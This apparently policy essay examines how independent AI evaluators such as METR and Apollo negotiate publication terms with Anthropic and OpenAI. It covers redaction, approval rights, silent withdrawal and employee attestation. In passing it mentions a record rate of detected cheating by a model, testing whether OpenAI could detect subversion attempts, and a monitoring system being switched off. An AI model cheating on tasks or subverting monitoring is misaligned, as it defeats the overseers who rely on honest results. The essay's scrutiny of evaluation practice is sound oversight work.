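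Cooling-off periods could restrict moves in either direction between developers and evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) shows how little current rules cover. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, includes a checklist question about whether an evaluator's staff work for the developer at the same time. One evaluator in METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and the correct answer to that question was still "No". Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the question required.

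Someone who hopes to join a developer has a more direct reason to please it than someone who has left and sold their shares. An evaluator would lose little expertise by taking people off an evaluation as soon as they start job talks with the developer, but it would lose a great deal by banning former employees, who know how the systems work and where a company might hide a problem.

As a compromise used in medicine, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let experts with a relevant industry tie join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. An evaluator could likewise let a developer's former employees explain the developer's systems while others decide on the findings. Even disclosure alone would help. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, while the AEF-1 question covers only current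 ones.

Accreditation could make such rules binding, if someone other than the evaluators wrote them. METR contributed to AEF-1, and Bak-Coleman found that roughly a third of the standard's 39 references are to its authors' own work and that it largely ignores research on conflicts of interest in other fields. AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling its evaluator but leaves a gap by allowing a rival developer to do so, as long as the evaluator discloses any stake the rival holds. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but an accrediting body would have to decide how large a competitor's stake can be.

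Strict accreditation would also shrink an already small field of evaluators. A rule against every social tie could disqualify much of METR and leave the work to consulting firms, which have fewer personal ties to the developers but do more business with them. An accrediting body that started with rules on money, job talks and competitors' stakes would exclude far fewer experts, and it could tighten the rules on personal ties as more people learned to do the work.

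## What evaluators are allowed to publish

An evaluator willing to criticise a developer may still be unable to explain the criticism publicly. Much of what it learns about unreleased models and internal systems is confidential, so its agreement with the developer limits what it can publish. These limits vary a great deal, even between two reports by the same evaluator about the same company.

### What the agreements control

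If a developer has the right to approve the text, the evaluator cannot publish its report without the developer's consent. A right of redaction lets the developer have confidential information removed, but not block the report or rewrite its conclusions. However, if the developer removes enough facts, readers may have little reason to believe the conclusions.

An evaluator with a right to disclose redactions can tell readers that information is missing. Without that right, a heavily redacted report may look complete. Silent exit lets a company leave an assessment before publication without the public learning that it took part. Under an attestation rule, the evaluator cannot publish what employees say in conversation until the company formally confirms it, though the rule may exempt facts that the evaluator can establish independently.

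METR set out its own position on 14 October 2026 in its approach to risk assessment. Under that approach, Anthropic could redact any non-public fact from the November reports, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

### Approval before publication

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's lawyers also reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* describes that review as a departure from METR's usual practice.

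The report on GPT-5.6 Sol included a record rate of detected cheating, so a developer with a right of approval will sometimes allow unfavorable findings to be published. But readers of an approved report cannot know what an earlier draft contained. An evaluator may also drop a claim that it expects the developer to reject.

METR staff published a review of Anthropic's misalignment argument on 20 October, and Anthropic also had the power to veto that review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that the changes they made during the company's review were mostly to wording and did not alter their conclusions. Their account can't show whether they wrote more cautiously because Anthropic had a veto. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its newer terms, and they expected future reviews to have different terms.

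### Leaving without notice

METR obtained better terms on approval for its Frontier Risk Report on four companies. It first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could use, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft one week before publication, but only for their information. METR made minor edits in response to their comments, to improve accuracy or add information.

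METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, some of which required it to submit reports for approval. It also admitted that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. As a result, some interesting details that supported its main claims were left out without a note.

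If companies can withdraw from an assessment without anyone disclosing it, the published reports can mislead readers even if every one is accurate. Suppose that evaluators begin assessing 200 companies, and that 100 of them would get a bad finding. If 60 of those 100 withdraw, along with 5 of the other 100, evaluators publish 135 reports. Only 40 of these, or about 30%, contain a bad finding, compared with 50% if no company had withdrawn.

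| | Begin | Withdraw | Appear in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad finding | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| No bad finding | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Total | 200 | 65 | 135 |

Only 40 of the 135 published reports, or about 30%, contain a bad finding, although the true rate is 50%. In general, if *b* is the true share of bad findings, *w* the share of companies with bad findings that withdraw, and *v* the share of other companies that withdraw, then:

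published share = *b*(1 − *w*) / [*b*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *v*)]

If *w* and *v* are equal, the published share is the same as the true share. Withdrawals distort the published share only when they are related to the findings, as they probably would be if companies could see a draft or guess the result.

An evaluator could partly undo the damage by publishing the number of withdrawals. Readers who knew that 65 of the 200 companies had withdrawn could calculate that between 20% and 52.5% of the 200 had a bad finding, depending on how many of the 65 did, so 30% might be much too low. Naming the companies that withdrew would have a stronger effect. In this example, 60 of the 65 had a bad finding, so the public would rightly treat a withdrawal as a bad sign, and companies would gain much less by withdrawing.

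These percentages are invented, and nothing suggests that any company left METR's pilot, but readers can't rule it out. Letting companies leave silently may have been a reasonable way to persuade rivals to join a voluntary exercise that nobody had tried before. If METR repeats the exercise, this option would work less well for the first four companies, because readers will notice if one of them is missing.

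### What employees tell evaluators

Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI has an attestation rule as well as redaction rules. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training gave the models and another on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect attempts at subversion. Both will list questions Apollo could not assess.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The ban on redacting findings just because they are unfavorable is welcome but hard to enforce, because information can be both unfavorable and confidential. For example, OpenAI could ask Apollo to redact a log of a safeguard failing and truthfully say that the log contains details of how the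 safeguard works.

The attestation rule covers anything Apollo learns by talking to employees. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in OpenAI's records or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule protects OpenAI against mistakes and rumours, since an employee may know only part of what happened. However, OpenAI could decline because the engineer is wrong or because the engineer is right, and readers could not tell which. The rule also makes it more important for Apollo to see plenty of records, because it needs OpenAI's cooperation to publish any statement it cannot check itself.

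Employees may also be reluctant to speak. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers about six weeks before it signed its agreements with Apollo and three other organisations. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly given confidential company information to a third-party AI safety organisation. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and had broken the trust its work depends on (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

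Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the researchers shared and why. Any company might dismiss an employee who gave away its training methods. Dismissing someone for telling an evaluator about a failed safeguard would be much harder to defend, because outside evaluation is supposed to uncover such failures. OpenAI reached its conclusion through its own investigation, so the conclusion does not settle the question for outsiders.

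Whatever the facts, other employees now have a reason to say only what the company has cleared. They have little legal protection. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to company managers, but it does not cover reports to outside evaluators. Evaluators could ask developers to promise in the contract not to punish staff for answering questions within the agreed scope.

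### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the clearest example of an evaluator being allowed to publish its conclusions but not most of its best evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR used the free tokens Anthropic gave it mostly to analyse data.

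METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. This conclusion draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method added about as much uncertainty as statistical error did.

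When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the recent growth look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its scores could be the better guide to real progress.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but considered this substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, this estimate implies that Anthropic would be working about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's contribution. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. According to Mowshowitz, METR also observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

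Anthropic let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But METR wrote at the top of the assessment that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

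Jurkovic and colleagues had less freedom to publish than METR had under the newer terms, yet their review appeared without redactions. They had worked from a single document and reported mainly their opinion of its arguments. METR's assessment drew on internal data, which made it more valuable but also gave Anthropic much more to redact.

| Work | What the developer can do | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
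|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Leave silently, redact its own information | Redactions, which METR noted only if highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | That Anthropic made no redactions |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | That redactions exist and whether findings depend on them |
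| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Request redaction of confidential information, decline to confirm what employees say | How redactions and refusals to confirm limit the conclusions |

### A conclusion without its evidence

Readers have to treat much of METR's assessment as expert testimony. They know what competent people concluded from the data, but they can't check whether the data supports those conclusions, which matters more for some claims than for others.

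The claim that progress has sped up is the easiest to accept, because METR published its benchmark estimates, including those that weaken its case, and nearly all of them support the claim. The claim about the cause is harder to assess. Benchmark scores can't show why progress is faster, so readers depend more on METR's interpretation of what it saw inside the company. The 80% figure is an informed guess rather than a measurement.

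The finding about bottlenecks needs evidence most. That nobody observed a bottleneck is informative only if somebody looked where one would appear, and readers cannot judge how thorough the search was without seeing what METR examined. Yet this finding has large implications because it bears on whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz wrote that the assessment had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner.

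When an evaluator depends on a company, a finding the company would dislike usually deserves extra trust. It is unclear whether Anthropic would dislike this one. The company warns that faster AI research is dangerous, but faster research also appeals to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. METR had no financial reason to please those investors, but the finding doesn't deserve the extra trust that a clearly embarrassing one would.

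Anthropic told a British parliamentary committee in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. This adds little because METR had relied on Anthropic's own data, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. It does suggest that METR did not badly misread the data.

A reader can therefore reasonably believe that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but should be at least as uncertain as METR about how much. The redacted assessment gives people who already distrust METR little reason to change their minds. This is probably the worst effect of the redactions, because an assessment meant to settle a dispute between a company and its critics has to persuade the critics too.

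### Anthropic's reason and the case for open evidence

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because if AI research is speeding up dangerously, publishing a leading company's methods could help others catch up and make the problem worse.

But the same information is commercially valuable, as Anthropic also told the committee in its letter. Outsiders cannot tell which consideration led to a particular redaction. In October, Anthropic said that evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Three weeks later, the public received the conclusions but less than half of the best evidence.

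Anthropic's August risk report gives reason to doubt that everything the company withholds would help a rival. According to Brinsa, Anthropic estimated the speed-up in the private version at just below a factor of two and said this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. The private version also included a caveat, missing from the public one, that the true factor might exceed two. Competitors might have learned something about Anthropic's pace from this caveat, but not how to match it. The caveat has since become public, which suggests that Anthropic could have included it in August.

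Ajeya Cotra argued for openness on 25 September, six weeks before METR published its assessment. She thinks it is too early to verify companies' safety claims, so she wants outside investigators to concentrate on producing and publishing new evidence about the risk of losing control of AI. Other scientists could then form their own views without relying on the evaluator's judgement.

Cotra argues that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. Legal and social barriers make it difficult for competitors to share details privately, and attempts to arrange this have not gone well. Published reports rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a method and test it on its own models. Without such tests, the industry will struggle to agree on technical standards.

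Cotra also wants scientists outside the companies to have a say in those standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from faster development than company employees do. They currently know too little about what happens inside the companies to contribute much.

Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable and that evaluators do not have time to publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but did not include its prompts or code. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret its findings about as well as she could, which was not true of the November assessment.

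Her argument is strongest for evidence about safeguards. If one company learns how another's monitoring failed, it can fix the same fault in its own, and the public benefits even if the company that disclosed the failure loses a small advantage. The argument is weaker for evidence about research speed, because the details that best support METR's conclusion may also help competitors most. Developers should therefore need a stronger justification to redact evidence about safeguards than evidence about research speed.

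Some evidence could also be published later. A computing power figure that helps a competitor today may be of little use to them in a year, but readers could still use it to check whether METR's reasoning was sound. Until then, a range or a rounded number might be enough. Neither option would work for a training method that stays valuable for years.

Developers could also show the evidence to people who do not build AI models. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

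Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne is right that the risk of helping competitors is mainly a reason not to publish the report. Showing it privately to a committee of politicians would still carry some risk, because every additional reader could leak it, and the committee may lack the expertise to judge the evidence. The AI Security Institute would be a better first reader. It already tests Anthropic's models and handles confidential information, and its staff could tell the committee whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

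Anthropic has a particular reason to accept such an arrangement. According to White's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. To enforce that limit, a government would have to measure how fast a company's research is moving, and it would need to see the kind of evidence that Anthropic has so far declined to show the committee.
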